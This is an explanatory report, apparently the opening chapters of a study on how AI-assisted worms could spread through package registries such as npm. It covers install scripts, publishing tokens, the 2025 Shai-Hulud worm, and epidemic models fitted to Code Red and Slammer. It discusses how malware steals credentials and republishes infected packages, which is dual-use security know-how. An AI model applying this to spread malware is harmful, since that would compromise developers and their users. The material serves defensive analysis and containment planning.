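# Modeling how AI-assisted worms could spread through package ecosystems

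## Package registries and the worms that spread through them

Most software contains a great deal of code that its developers did not write. A developer who needs to parse dates or draw a chart usually downloads a package, a bundle of reusable code that someone else maintains. Packages come from package registries, which are public services that store packages and provide them to anyone. A registry usually serves one programming language, such as npm for JavaScript and the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python. The npm registry held over 1.7 million packages by September 2021, according to *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022).

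A package worm is malware that spreads through a package registry. It uses publishing rights stolen from one victim to release infected versions of other packages, and some of the people who install those become the next victims. These worms have been spreading through npm since September 2025. They rely on the ordinary ways people install and publish code, which explain most of their unusual features.

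### What happens during an install

npm is both a package registry and the command-line program developers use to install packages from it. The company that built them, also called npm, has belonged to the code-hosting service GitHub since 2020. When a developer runs the install command with a package's name, the program downloads that package and every package it depends on, directly or indirectly. It unpacks them into the project's folder and runs any setup scripts they include.

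If package A needs package B, B is a dependency of A, and A is a dependent of B. These relationships are transitive when they run through other packages. In an example from npm's manual for the install command, A needs B and C, B needs C, and C needs D. Installing A therefore installs all four, although A's author may not know about D. Real dependency trees are much larger. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an estimate that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages.

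A package usually specifies a range of versions for each dependency rather than one exact version. npm's *Types of Dependencies* lists the forms a range can take, from a single version to an asterisk that accepts any version. Ranges rely on a numbering convention. Under npm's guidelines, a bug fix to version 1.0.4 should be released as 1.0.5, a new feature that breaks nothing as 1.1.0, and a change that may break dependents' code as 2.0.0. A tilde, as in ~1.0.4, accepts only the bug fixes. A caret, as in ^1.0.4, also accepts new features, so it allows later versions below 2.0.0. npm writes a caret by default when a developer adds a package, according to the npm blog post that introduced its range calculator.

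A caret range lets fixes reach dependent packages automatically, and it lets an attacker's release reach them the same way. Suppose C accepts ^1.0.4 of D, and someone publishes D 1.0.5 this morning. A fresh install of A this afternoon will ordinarily fetch the new D, even though the maintainers of A, B and C have done nothing and may not know about the release.

A lockfile interrupts this. Whenever npm changes the set of installed packages, it writes a file that records each package's exact version, where it came from, and a cryptographic hash of its contents. Developers store the file with their source code so that colleagues and servers later install the same versions, even if newer ones have come out. Continuous integration (CI) servers build, test and often publish software automatically, and they may install a project's whole dependency tree many times a day.

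A lockfile's protection has gaps. The plain install command uses the locked versions only while they fit the project's declared ranges; otherwise, npm picks new versions and rewrites the file. The stricter clean install command, meant for CI, never rewrites the lockfile and stops with an error if there is a mismatch. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, npm also ignores this kind of lockfile anywhere except in the root project, the one the developer is working on. The maintainer of A may have locked D to a good version, but people who install A don't get that lock. (npm has a publishable variant, which it recommends mainly for command-line tools.) So a lockfile protects people who reinstall an existing project, but does little for anyone starting a new one, adding a package or taking updates. A developer who creates a lockfile while an infected release is available locks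 in that release.

An install script is code in a package that runs automatically when someone installs the package. Maintainers use install scripts to compile parts of a package for a particular machine or to download extra files. Few packages need them. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* reports that 2.2% of packages declare one, and npm's *scripts* advises maintainers that they should almost never set one explicitly. But installing a package has traditionally run the scripts of every package in its dependency tree, including those five levels down, with all the user's privileges and before the user has run any of the package's code. A malicious script can therefore read the developer's files, reach the network and inspect environment variables, the named settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys.

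This default changed with npm 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July 2026. Dependencies' scripts now run only if the project has approved them. Older versions still run them by default.

### Who can publish

Every release reaches the registry through a publishing identity, meaning any account, token or automated workflow that can release a new version of a package. A maintainer with an account can log in and publish by hand. A token is a secret string that stands in for the login, and maintainers give tokens to scripts and CI servers so that they can publish releases unattended. According to npm's documentation, tokens can leak into CI logs, often carry broader permissions than the job needs, and remain usable by a thief until somebody revokes them.

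Trusted publishing is the newer arrangement. The maintainer registers a particular CI workflow with the registry, which then accepts releases from that workflow using short-lived credentials, so there is no stored token to steal. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and more than 13,000 projects had adopted it by the time Seth Michael Larson of the Python Software Foundation described the scheme for other registries in 2025. It became available to all npm users on 31 July 2025, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), about six weeks before the first big npm worm.

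Provenance is a signed record of the workflow that built a release, which lets a user check where the package came from. npm generates it automatically for public packages that use trusted publishing from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab, but not for those published through the CI provider CircleCI. The record covers only origin, so if an attacker slips malicious code into the source that a legitimate workflow builds, the malicious package will still have accurate provenance.

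Larson argues for trusted publishing but warns that it won't solve everything, partly because it doesn't automatically replace the older ways of publishing. After a maintainer sets up a trusted workflow, npm still accepts releases made by hand or with a token until the maintainer forbids tokens in the package's settings. One package may have several human maintainers, some forgotten tokens and as many as ten trusted workflows, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of them.

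*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a measurement study, reconstructed twelve attacks between 2018 and 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI. In six the attacker held only a publishing token, and in the other six the maintainer's whole registry account. The even split is weak evidence of how often attackers use each. The study counted an attack only if a public write-up attributed it to stolen credentials or tokens, which leaves out cases where attackers subverted a workflow and stole nothing, and it included only one or two packages from each large worm campaign.

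### How a package worm spreads

A worm starts from one compromised project. According to GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026), attackers usually get in by phishing a maintainer for account access or exploiting a weakness in the project's CI workflows. The attacker then releases an infected version of the project's package. Developers and CI servers install it, many of them automatically because their version ranges accept it. The malware searches for credentials, and if it finds any that can publish packages, it uses them to release infected versions of the victim's own packages, which their dependents start installing.

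This loop doesn't require an install script. Malicious code can also sit in the body of a package and run when a program first uses it. According to GitHub, attackers prefer install scripts because they run immediately. A worm could still spread through a registry where no install scripts ran, but more slowly.

Older internet worms run on one machine and send traffic to others, exploiting a flaw in whatever software is listening there. The owner of the next machine doesn't have to do anything. A package worm instead leaves an infected release in the registry and spreads when a person or server installs it, so its pace depends on how often they fetch new releases. A firewall that blocks unsolicited connections doesn't help, because the victim's own machine makes the request. There is also no flaw to patch in the usual sense, because the version range, the script and the token all work as designed.

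Infected machines also vary more in their ability to spread a package worm than an older worm. A machine infected by an older worm can attack others immediately. Many machines that install an infected package cannot spread the worm through the registry because their owners have never published anything, though the malware may steal passwords for later use. But infecting one maintainer with rights to fifty packages can produce fifty infected releases, each of which any number of people can install until someone takes it down. Every copy also has to pass through a central service that can refuse it, whereas older worms moved directly from machine to machine.

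### The 2016 warning

The registries already knew about this risk. In early January 2016, researcher Sam Saccone told npm that its design would allow a self-replicating worm, and supplied a demonstration. Within days, npm replied that the system was working as intended and that there were no current plans to change it. In late March, the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that manages the disclosure of software flaws, published the issue as vulnerability note VU#319816.

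CERT/CC's note *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) warned that three features, each harmless enough alone, could together let a worm reach the majority of the npm ecosystem. Version ranges let a dependency's maintainer push new code to the packages that depended on it. Developers stayed logged in to npm until they chose to log out, so any code that ran during an install could publish in their name. And nearly everyone who wrote software for Node.js, the main system for running JavaScript outside a browser, used the same registry. CERT/CC was "currently unaware of a practical solution" and could suggest only workarounds: logging out after publishing, locking dependencies, and switching off install scripts.

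npm's public reply, npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, conceded the facts. The company could not guarantee that packages on the registry were safe, and manual inspection of every release, as in a mobile app store, would cost far too much. It judged install scripts more useful than the risk of worms was serious, and it pointed out that a malicious package could do its damage when a program used it, scripts or no scripts. In a statement attached to the CERT/CC note, npm added that any measure short of removing scripts would mean guessing in advance what an arbitrary program will do, a task it likened to the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no general procedure can answer.

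That argument is sound against scanners that promise to catch every bad script, but it doesn't apply to the simpler option of running only the scripts a user has approved, which GitHub adopted in npm 12 ten years later. The developer David Bruant (2016) made much the same complaint within two weeks in *Defeating the npm worm*. He objected that users had to turn on every protection npm recommended, and that npm had not really dealt with the threat because it had changed no defaults.

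npm's main assurance lay elsewhere, in its control of the registry. It monitored how often people published, expected a spreading worm to set off alarms, and could then halt all publishing while installs continued, remove the infected releases and restore the last good versions. When the worm did come, in September 2025, this capacity to react did not keep it small. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) reported over 500 affected packages two weeks after the first disclosure, and described a worm, Shai-Hulud, that spread by stealing credentials and publishing automatically, much as the 2016 note had feared.

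A switch that stops all publishing works only after someone notices a reason to use it. In 2016, npm did not estimate how long that would take or how far a worm might spread in the meantime. Any estimate depends on how fast a package worm can spread when every step must wait for an install, regardless of whether a person or an AI system wrote the worm. The other question is where the worm can be contained: on the machines that install packages, at the publishing identities whose credentials it steals, or in the registry that every copy must pass through.

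## Models of worms that scan the internet

The models that researchers use to estimate a worm's speed grew out of the Code Red outbreak of 19 July 2001. Code Red spread among computers running IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Each infected computer probed random internet addresses, and any vulnerable machine it reached became infected and began probing too. Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under fourteen hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. They did this mostly by recording which machines sent traffic to a large block of unused addresses, which nobody has much reason to contact.

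Stuart Staniford, a security researcher, had an equation for the Code Red outbreak by early the next morning. He called it "late night, hasty math" in *Code-Red* (Staniford, 2001), a post to a security mailing list. The equation held up, and *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) gave it the form that later work has built on.

### The logistic model

Suppose that N vulnerable machines are on the internet and that a share a of them is infected at time t. Let K be the worm's infection rate at the start, meaning the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour while almost all the others are still clean. Later, a share a of its hits lands on machines that already have the worm, so it causes only K(1 − a) new infections per hour. There are Na infected machines doing this. In a short time dt, the number of new infections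 is therefore

N da = (N a) K (1 − a) dt

and dividing by N dt gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a).

This is the logistic equation, which biologists had long used for epidemics and for populations with limited room to grow. To solve it, move everything containing a to the left, which gives da / (a(1 − a)) = K dt, and integrate both sides. The result is

ln(a / (1 − a)) = K (t − T), or equivalently a = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T))).

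T is a constant of integration, the time when half the machines are infected. The curve is S-shaped, because infections grow exponentially at first and then slowly level off as the worm runs out of uninfected machines.

Staniford and colleagues called this the random constant spread model. They assumed that N is fixed, so nobody patches a machine or switches one off. They also assumed that every infected machine has the same K whatever its hardware or connection, which they acknowledged was only an approximation. Finally, they assumed that infected machines choose targets completely at random and stay infected for good.

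The number of vulnerable machines, N, drops out of the final equation but still affects the worm's speed through K. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so a random probe hits a vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32. A worm that sends r probes per hour from each victim has K = rN/2^32. If twice as many machines run the vulnerable software, the worm spreads twice as fast.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to hourly counts of probes arriving at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They used probe counts because these rise in proportion to the total number of infected machines. The number of distinct attackers recorded at a site lags behind, since each newly infected machine takes a while to reach any particular address. The best fit had K = 1.8 per hour.

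While a is small, 1 − a is close to 1 and the infected share grows like e^(Kt), which doubles every (ln 2)/K hours. With K = 1.8, that is 0.385 hours, or 23 minutes. In the same solution, ln(a/(1 − a)) rises from −ln 9 to +ln 9 as the infected share goes from 10% to 90%, which takes 2(ln 9)/K, or about 2.4 hours. Getting from a single infected machine to 10% of 360,000 takes almost six hours, so few machines are infected for most of the outbreak.

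*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) and the longer article that followed, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), give a longer doubling time for Code Red, about 37 minutes, without a derivation. Part of the gap probably comes from a different fit. The Code Red case study by Moore and colleagues appears to have used K = 1.6, which makes the doubling time 26 minutes. The rest looks like the result of confusing the doubling time with 1/K, the time the infected population takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). With K = 1.6, 1/K is 37.5 minutes. If the logistic fit is right, 23 to 26 minutes is the better figure for the doubling time.

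Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to, and it started again on 1 August. Fitting the model to the August outbreak gave a K of about 0.7, which means the number of infections doubled roughly every hour. Since the program was the same, Staniford and colleagues concluded that the vulnerable population had shrunk to a little under 40% of its July size. More direct evidence suggested that fewer machines had been repaired. Moore and colleagues checked ten thousand of the July victims every day and found that only about 32% had been patched before the worm came back. They also counted some 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, about three quarters of the July total. A fitted K reflects everything that affects the worm's spread, including filters and machines that happen to be off, so a fall in K is a rough guide to patching.

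### Slammer and the limits of bandwidth

Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the year before. Moore and colleagues found that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. During the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine outages.

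Slammer chose its targets at random, as Code Red had, but sent probes much faster. Code Red opened a connection to an address and waited for an answer or a time-out before moving on. Slammer fitted into a single small packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Each infected machine averaged about 4,000 probes per second in the early phase, compared with roughly 6 for Code Red according to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*.

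The preliminary report by Moore and colleagues equates a doubling time of 8.5 seconds with an infection rate K of 7 per minute, but these figures are inconsistent. At 7 per minute, 1/K is 8.6 seconds and the doubling time is 5.9 seconds. With a probe rate r of 4,000 per second and N = 75,000 vulnerable machines, K = rN/2^32 is about 4.2 infections per minute, and the doubling time is ten seconds. This is much closer to 8.5 seconds than to 5.9, so probably the measured doubling time is correct and the infection rate was closer to 5 per minute.

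Slammer's spread followed the logistic curve for about the first 40 seconds. Its scanning peaked at more than 55 million probes per second after about three minutes, then stayed almost level while the number of infected machines was still rising. Vern Paxson, one of the researchers, explained on a network operators' mailing list that a single infected machine could often fill the link connecting its site to the internet, so further infections behind the same link added nothing to the worm's overall scanning.

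In the logistic model, new infections depend on both the infected share, a, and the clean share, 1 − a. Once new victims stop adding to the worm's total probing rate, growth is no longer exponential. The infected share drops out as a factor, leaving da/dt = c(1 − a), where c is the rate at which the whole worm hits any given address. At 55 million probes per second, each address receives one about every 78 seconds, so the clean share falls to a tenth of its size in about three minutes. Without this limit on probing, an infection rate of 5 per minute would have taken Slammer from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in under three minutes.

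Network operators at many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by the standards of the time. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine.

### Removal and the reproduction number

The logistic model has no way for an outbreak to fail. Given enough time, the worm infects everything. Epidemiologists add recovery with a model that goes back to Kermack and McKendrick, usually known as SIR. It divides the N machines into S susceptible ones, I infectious ones, and Z removed ones, which someone has cleaned or cut off and which cannot catch the worm again. (Most textbooks write R for the last group. Here R stands only for the reproduction number.) The equations are

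dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

dZ/dt = γ I

Here β is the infection rate, the same quantity as K above, and γ is the removal rate. An infected machine stays infectious for 1/γ hours on average. Setting γ to zero gives back the logistic equation.

The reproduction number R is the average number of new infections that one infection causes in a population where everyone else is susceptible. One infected machine infects β others per hour for 1/γ hours, so R = β/γ. The second equation is equivalent to dI/dt = (βS/N − γ)I, so the outbreak grows only while S/N is larger than γ/β, which is 1/R. If R is below 1, the outbreak shrinks from the start, so R = 1 is the epidemic threshold for this model.

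If R is above 1, the number of infectious machines rises until the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R, then declines, and some machines are never infected. Dividing the first equation by the third and integrating gives S = N e^(−RZ/N), so an outbreak that starts small and runs its course infects a final share z of the population that satisfies 1 − z = e^(−Rz). This share is about 80% for R = 2 and about 31% for R = 1.2. Patching a share p of the machines in advance lowers the effective reproduction number to R(1 − p), so defenders can prevent an outbreak by patching more than 1 − 1/R of the machines.

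An outbreak's early growth depends on the difference β − γ, so worms with the same R can spread at different speeds. The doubling time is (ln 2)/(β − γ). A worm with β = 1.8 and γ = 0.9 per hour has R = 2 and doubles every 46 minutes. One with both rates a hundred times smaller also has R = 2 but takes more than three days to double. Both would eventually infect the same 80%, but defenders would have far longer to respond to the second.

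For Code Red, with β = 1.8 per hour, defenders would have had to clean or isolate each infected machine within 33 minutes on average to hold R to 1. The survey by Moore and colleagues found that the share of previously infected machines that had been patched rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day in the last week of July 2001.

### Patching and congestion

A constant removal rate is not very realistic either. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, pointed out two things that changed during the outbreak. As news of Code Red spread, more people patched, filtered or unplugged their machines, including machines that the worm had not reached. And the mass of probes overloaded some routers, which slowed the worm down. Their two-factor model adds both:

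dS/dt = −β(t) S I − dQ/dt

dQ/dt = μ S J

dZ/dt = γ I

β(t) = β₀ (1 − I/N)^η

Q counts the machines that people protect before infection. J is the number of machines ever infected, I + Z. In the second equation, protection spreads somewhat like an epidemic, because the remaining owners act faster as J grows. The exponent η sets how strongly congestion slows the worm. Zou and colleagues defined β per pair of machines, so the initial reproduction number in their notation is β₀N/γ. For Code Red they chose a population of one million, β₀N = 0.8 and γ = 0.05 per unit of model time, so R starts at 16.

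The new model matched the logistic one for the outbreak's early phase, but its later curve looked more like the recorded one. In simulations, the worm's growth began to slow when about half the machines had been infected, compared with about 80% in the logistic model. The new model also reproduced the fall in probes during the last hours before midnight UTC, which the logistic model cannot do because its number of infected machines never goes down. The two models gave different estimates of how far the worm spread. Staniford and colleagues thought it had come close to saturation several hours before it shut itself off, while Zou and colleagues put the infected share at about 60% at 19:00 UTC.

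The better fit is weaker evidence for the two factors than it seems, partly because Zou and colleagues chose five parameters to match the data and acknowledged that they could not determine them in advance for a new worm. The decline before midnight may also have had other causes. Moore and colleagues found that in August the number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell as people turned off their office computers. Over 40% of the July victims were in the United States, where the late UTC evening is the afternoon. Some machines with fast clocks may also have reached the worm's midnight cut-off early. A model that counts all of these as removals fits the evening but would be wrong about the next morning, when people switch the same unpatched machines back on.

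The 60% figure also depends on the size of the vulnerable population, which nobody knew. Probe counts from a few sites give the shape of the curve but do not show whether the worm had infected most of a small population or part of a larger one.

### How quickly defenders would have to react

If people patch too slowly to matter, the remaining option is to block the worm's traffic. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how fast that would have to happen. Their simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines, about as many as Code Red infected, and each infected machine sent ten random probes per second. This gives an infection rate of about 3 per hour, compared with the K = 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues had fitted. The simulated worm needed about four hours to infect half the machines, while K = 1.8 implies about seven.

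Moore and colleagues compared two defences. With address blacklisting, each newly infected machine goes on a list, and the other machines ignore its traffic from then on. With content filtering, defenders extract a signature from the worm's code and block any packet that contains it. In both cases, the reaction time was the delay between an infection and when all the other machines could act on the information. They considered the worm contained if it had infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

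They ran each setting at least 100 times and reported the 95th percentile, because luck in the first few infections greatly affects the outcome. Four hours into an uncontrolled outbreak, 55% of the machines were infected on average, and 80% at the 95th percentile. Zou and colleagues had found almost no variation between their own 100 runs, probably because they started with ten infected machines and gave every copy of the worm the same delay between hits early on, which removes most of the luck.

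Against the Code Red-like worm, blacklisting worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and filtering worked if it was under two hours. The 20-minute limit follows from the SIR model. Blacklisting cuts off each machine a fixed time after its infection, so R is the infection rate multiplied by that time, and 3 per hour for a third of an hour gives an R of 1. With any longer delay, the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine, even if that took more than a day. With filtering, defenders need to identify the worm only once to stop every copy together, so the limit depends on how far the worm has spread by then. After two hours at 3 per hour, each initial infection has grown to about 400, a small part of the 360,000 vulnerable machines.

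These times shrink in proportion as the worm speeds up. To keep infections to 10% for a worm sending 100 probes per second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. (The paper also gives 18 minutes for a limit of 1%, but scaling down from the Code Red case suggests that 10% is right.) At 1,000 probes per second, filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer sent 4,000 probes per second against 75,000 machines, which is equivalent to a worm sending about 830 probes per second against 360,000. Defenders would have needed to identify it and have filters running everywhere in a little over two minutes.

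The filtering results also assume that one signature matches every copy. If a worm changes its code from one victim to the next, each signature stops only one machine, and filtering does no better than blacklisting.

These results assumed that everyone took part in containment. For a more realistic case, Moore and colleagues placed the actual Code Red victims on a map of the internet's constituent networks and let only some of those networks filter. With a two-hour reaction time, which contained the worm completely in the ideal case, filtering at the borders of 75% of customer networks still let the worm infect over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered all the traffic they carried, it infected less than 5%. Ten large providers alone were on almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines, a larger share than 75% of customer networks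 could cover.

Even small gaps in coverage mattered against faster worms. The 100 largest providers covered about 99% of the paths, but a worm sending 100 probes per second still infected at least 18% of the machines, however short the reaction time. Filtering 99% of the paths would cut such a worm's infection rate roughly from 30 per hour to about 0.3, which still lets it double about every two hours, or more than ten times in a day. In SIR terms, filtering most of the paths reduces β but removes no machines, and with γ at zero any positive infection rate is above the threshold.

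### Fits to later malware

Researchers have had few chances to test such models against newer worms, because good records of an outbreak from its first minutes are rare. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) uses recordings of WannaCry, a worm that spread to over 200,000 Windows computers in 2017 and encrypted their files for ransom. The recordings came from an isolated laboratory network of 51 virtual machines. Fifteen variants of the worm ran there, differing in how many scans they made at once and how long they paused between scans.

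Chernikova and colleagues noticed that infected machines attacked in bursts separated by irregular gaps, so they added a dormant state to the SIR model. In the resulting model, SIIDR, infectious machines go dormant at rate γ₁, infect no other machines while dormant, and become infectious again at rate γ₂. The researchers compared SIIDR with three standard models: SIR, SIS (in which recovered machines can be reinfected), and SEIR (in which newly infected machines are not infectious at first). They used the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

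SIIDR scored best on 14 of the 15 recordings, and SEIR scored best on the other, in which the worm showed almost no activity until seven infected machines appeared near the end. The plain SIR model often scored far worse. The dormant state leaves the reproduction number unchanged at β/γ, because a machine that keeps pausing has as much active time in total as one that doesn't. The pauses only spread its infections over a longer period. For several recordings, the estimated rates imply that infected machines were dormant more than 90% of the time.

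It is less clear how well these results apply to real outbreaks. Each recording included only five to ten infected machines. Chernikova and colleagues also added the dormant state after seeing gaps in the same recordings they then used to test it, and they cut off each recording when infections stopped, which discards some of the information about removal. For one variant, the estimated infection rate was 0.45 (standard deviation 0.26) and the removal rate was 0.66 (standard deviation 0.24). Dividing the two averages gives an R of about 0.7, which is below the epidemic threshold even though the worm infected five machines. That can happen by chance in such a small network. They also found that quite different parameter values explained the data about equally well for some variants, so a compartment model can closely match a past outbreak and still leave R uncertain. They suggested recording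 more than the number of infected machines.

In all of these models except the one with partial filtering, any infected machine can reach any other. This is reasonable for a worm that probes random addresses, and for a small local network like the one in the WannaCry experiments. Zou and colleagues excluded email viruses from their model because those can spread only to addresses in their victims' address books. Package worms can similarly reach only people who install something a victim can publish.

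## Spread over networks and the epidemic threshold

Like email viruses and package worms, a worm that spreads using stored logins is confined to links that existed before the outbreak. It can reach only the machines that accept those logins.

Network structure affects a worm's spread in two ways. First, an infected machine in the logistic model wastes few hits on machines that are already infected until the worm has reached much of the population. On a network it wastes them much sooner, because its few contacts include the machine that infected it and often some of that machine's other victims. Second, the number of contacts varies greatly. An outbreak may die out among machines with three contacts each but spread widely if it reaches one with a thousand.

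Researchers describe such a system as a network of nodes, which stand for machines or people, joined by links. A node's degree is the number of links it has.

### The first network models

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM modelled computer viruses this way in 1991, when most viruses travelled on floppy disks. A link from one machine to another meant that the first could infect the second directly. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, give the model's main equation, which in the notation of the SIR model is

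dI/dt = β⟨k⟩ I (1 − I/N) − γI

In an SIS model, a cleaned machine can catch the virus again. Let β be the infection rate along a single link, γ the rate at which infected machines are cleaned, and ⟨k⟩ the average number of links per machine. The outbreak dies out if β/γ is below the epidemic threshold, 1/⟨k⟩. Above the threshold, the number of infected machines settles at N(1 − γ/(β⟨k⟩)), where N is the total number of machines. For example, if β⟨k⟩ is five times γ, the outbreak settles with 80% of machines infected.

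This equation uses only the network's average degree, so it misses the effect of who is connected to whom. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that a virus can spread far more slowly than exponentially, even at a roughly constant pace, when people share software only within small circles. On a long chain of machines, for example, only the two at the ends of the infected stretch can infect new machines, however long the stretch grows.

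The IBM group used these models to explain six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known DOS viruses had caused an incident in these records. Even the successful ones took months or years to become widespread, and each reached only a small percentage of machines. According to *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), many viruses never appeared in incidents partly because they were below the threshold, and localized sharing could explain why the others spread slowly.

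### The eigenvalue threshold

The average degree is not enough to predict the epidemic threshold, as two simple networks show. In a ring, every node has two neighbours. In a star, one hub links to 100 leaves, which have no other links. The average degree is 2 in the ring and 1.98 in the star, so Kephart and White's formula gives both a threshold of about 0.5. But a virus can persist more easily in the star, because an infected hub can infect dozens of leaves before anyone cleans it, and any of those leaves can then reinfect the hub.

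Chakrabarti and colleagues found a threshold that accounts for this. It equals 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. This matrix has one row and one column for each node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere.

The eigenvalue λ can be found by repeated addition. Every node starts with the number 1, and in each round its new number is the sum of its neighbours' numbers. In the long run the numbers grow by a steady factor per round, and that factor is λ. After h rounds, a node's number equals the number of h-step routes that lead to it, so λ measures how quickly the number of possible infection routes grows with their length.

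In the ring, every number doubles each round, so λ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. In the star, the hub's number goes from 1 to 100 in the first round, while each leaf stays at 1. In the second round, the hub stays at 100 and each leaf rises to 100. The numbers grow by a factor of 100 every two rounds, which is an average factor of 10 per round. So λ is 10, the square root of the number of leaves, and the threshold is 0.1.

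The connection to outbreaks comes from the earliest phase, when few nodes are infected. Let x_i be the probability that node i is infected. Then

dx_i/dt = β (sum of x_j over the neighbours of i) − γ x_i

Computing the sum is the same operation as one round of the counting procedure, so in the long run the infection grows like e^((βλ − γ)t). It shrinks if βλ is less than γ, or equivalently if β/γ is below 1/λ.

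Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the threshold in simulations on six networks, including a map of links between the networks that make up the internet and two networks of email contacts. They infected every node at the start and ran each simulation 100 times. The infection died out when β/γ was below 1/λ and survived when β/γ was above it. The table compares the two thresholds for four of their networks and the two examples above.

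| Network | Nodes | Average degree | λ | Threshold from average degree | Threshold from λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | any number | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Star with 100 leaves | 101 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Star with 10,000 leaves | 10,001 | 2.0 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Links placed at random | 256 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Artificial network with hubs | 3,000 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 0.25 | 0.087 |
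| Internet map | 11,461 | 5.7 | 75.2 | 0.18 | 0.013 |

The two thresholds nearly agree when links are placed at random, because most nodes then have similar degrees. On the internet map, a virus could persist at one-thirteenth of the threshold infection rate calculated from the average degree.

The proof by Chakrabarti and colleagues assumes that the infection probabilities of neighbouring nodes are independent, which is not quite true. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley (2005), in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, proved without this assumption that below the threshold an outbreak among n nodes lasts at most (ln n + 1)/(γ − βλ) on average, even if every node is infected at the start. With 10,000 machines, a removal time of one day and βλ equal to half of γ, this bound is about 20 days.

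An outbreak always ends quickly if its infection rate is below 1/λ, but Ganesh and colleagues also showed that it may end quickly at higher rates. On a large star, even an infection rate three times the threshold gives an outbreak whose expected length grows only with the logarithm of the number of leaves. The threshold is therefore a cautious target for defenders.

### Networks with extreme hubs

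The threshold becomes very low in networks with very large hubs. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power, usually between −2 and −3. If the power is −3, nodes with 100 links are a thousand times rarer than nodes with 10, but a network of a million nodes still has many of them.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) argued that very large networks of this kind have no epidemic threshold. A random link is more likely to lead to a node with many links, since a node with 100 links is at the end of 100 of them. An infection therefore reaches the hubs quickly, and the hubs pass it on to many others. In a randomly wired network, this effect gives a threshold of ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, the average degree divided by the average squared degree. As a scale-free network grows, larger hubs appear and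 the average squared degree keeps increasing, so the threshold approaches zero.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked this with simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes with an average degree of 6. Infections persisted even when β/γ was far below 0.167, the threshold that the average degree gives, but few nodes were infected at any time. The two researchers estimate the infected share at about 2e^(−γ/(3β)), which is 7% when β/γ is 0.1 and 0.25% when it is 0.05.

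Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought the lack of an epidemic threshold in scale-free networks could explain why real viruses lasted so long without becoming common. In reports on 814 viruses that the magazine *Virus Bulletin* published between 1996 and 2000, the characteristic lifetime of a virus was between six and fourteen months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. In a model where everyone has about the same number of contacts, a virus can stay rare for that long only if its infection rate is barely above the threshold, and it would be odd for every virus to be that close to it. But the IBM group's localized sharing also explains the slow growth, and the records don't show which explanation is right.

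One objection raised in later work is that real networks are finite, so their largest hub has a limited degree and the threshold can't be exactly zero. This is correct but makes little practical difference. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that the threshold for the kind of network they had simulated is roughly 2/(3 ln N). With a million nodes, that is 0.048, less than a third of the value for a network where every node has six links. When the power is −2.5, the threshold is already nearly ten times lower than in an even network at only 10,000 nodes. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) likewise warns that ignoring the hubs can overestimate the threshold by one or more orders of magnitude.

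*Cumulative Merging Percolation and the epidemic transition of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model* (2019) found that in networks with fewer extreme hubs, where the power is steeper than −3, the threshold still falls as the network grows, but more slowly than 1/λ does.

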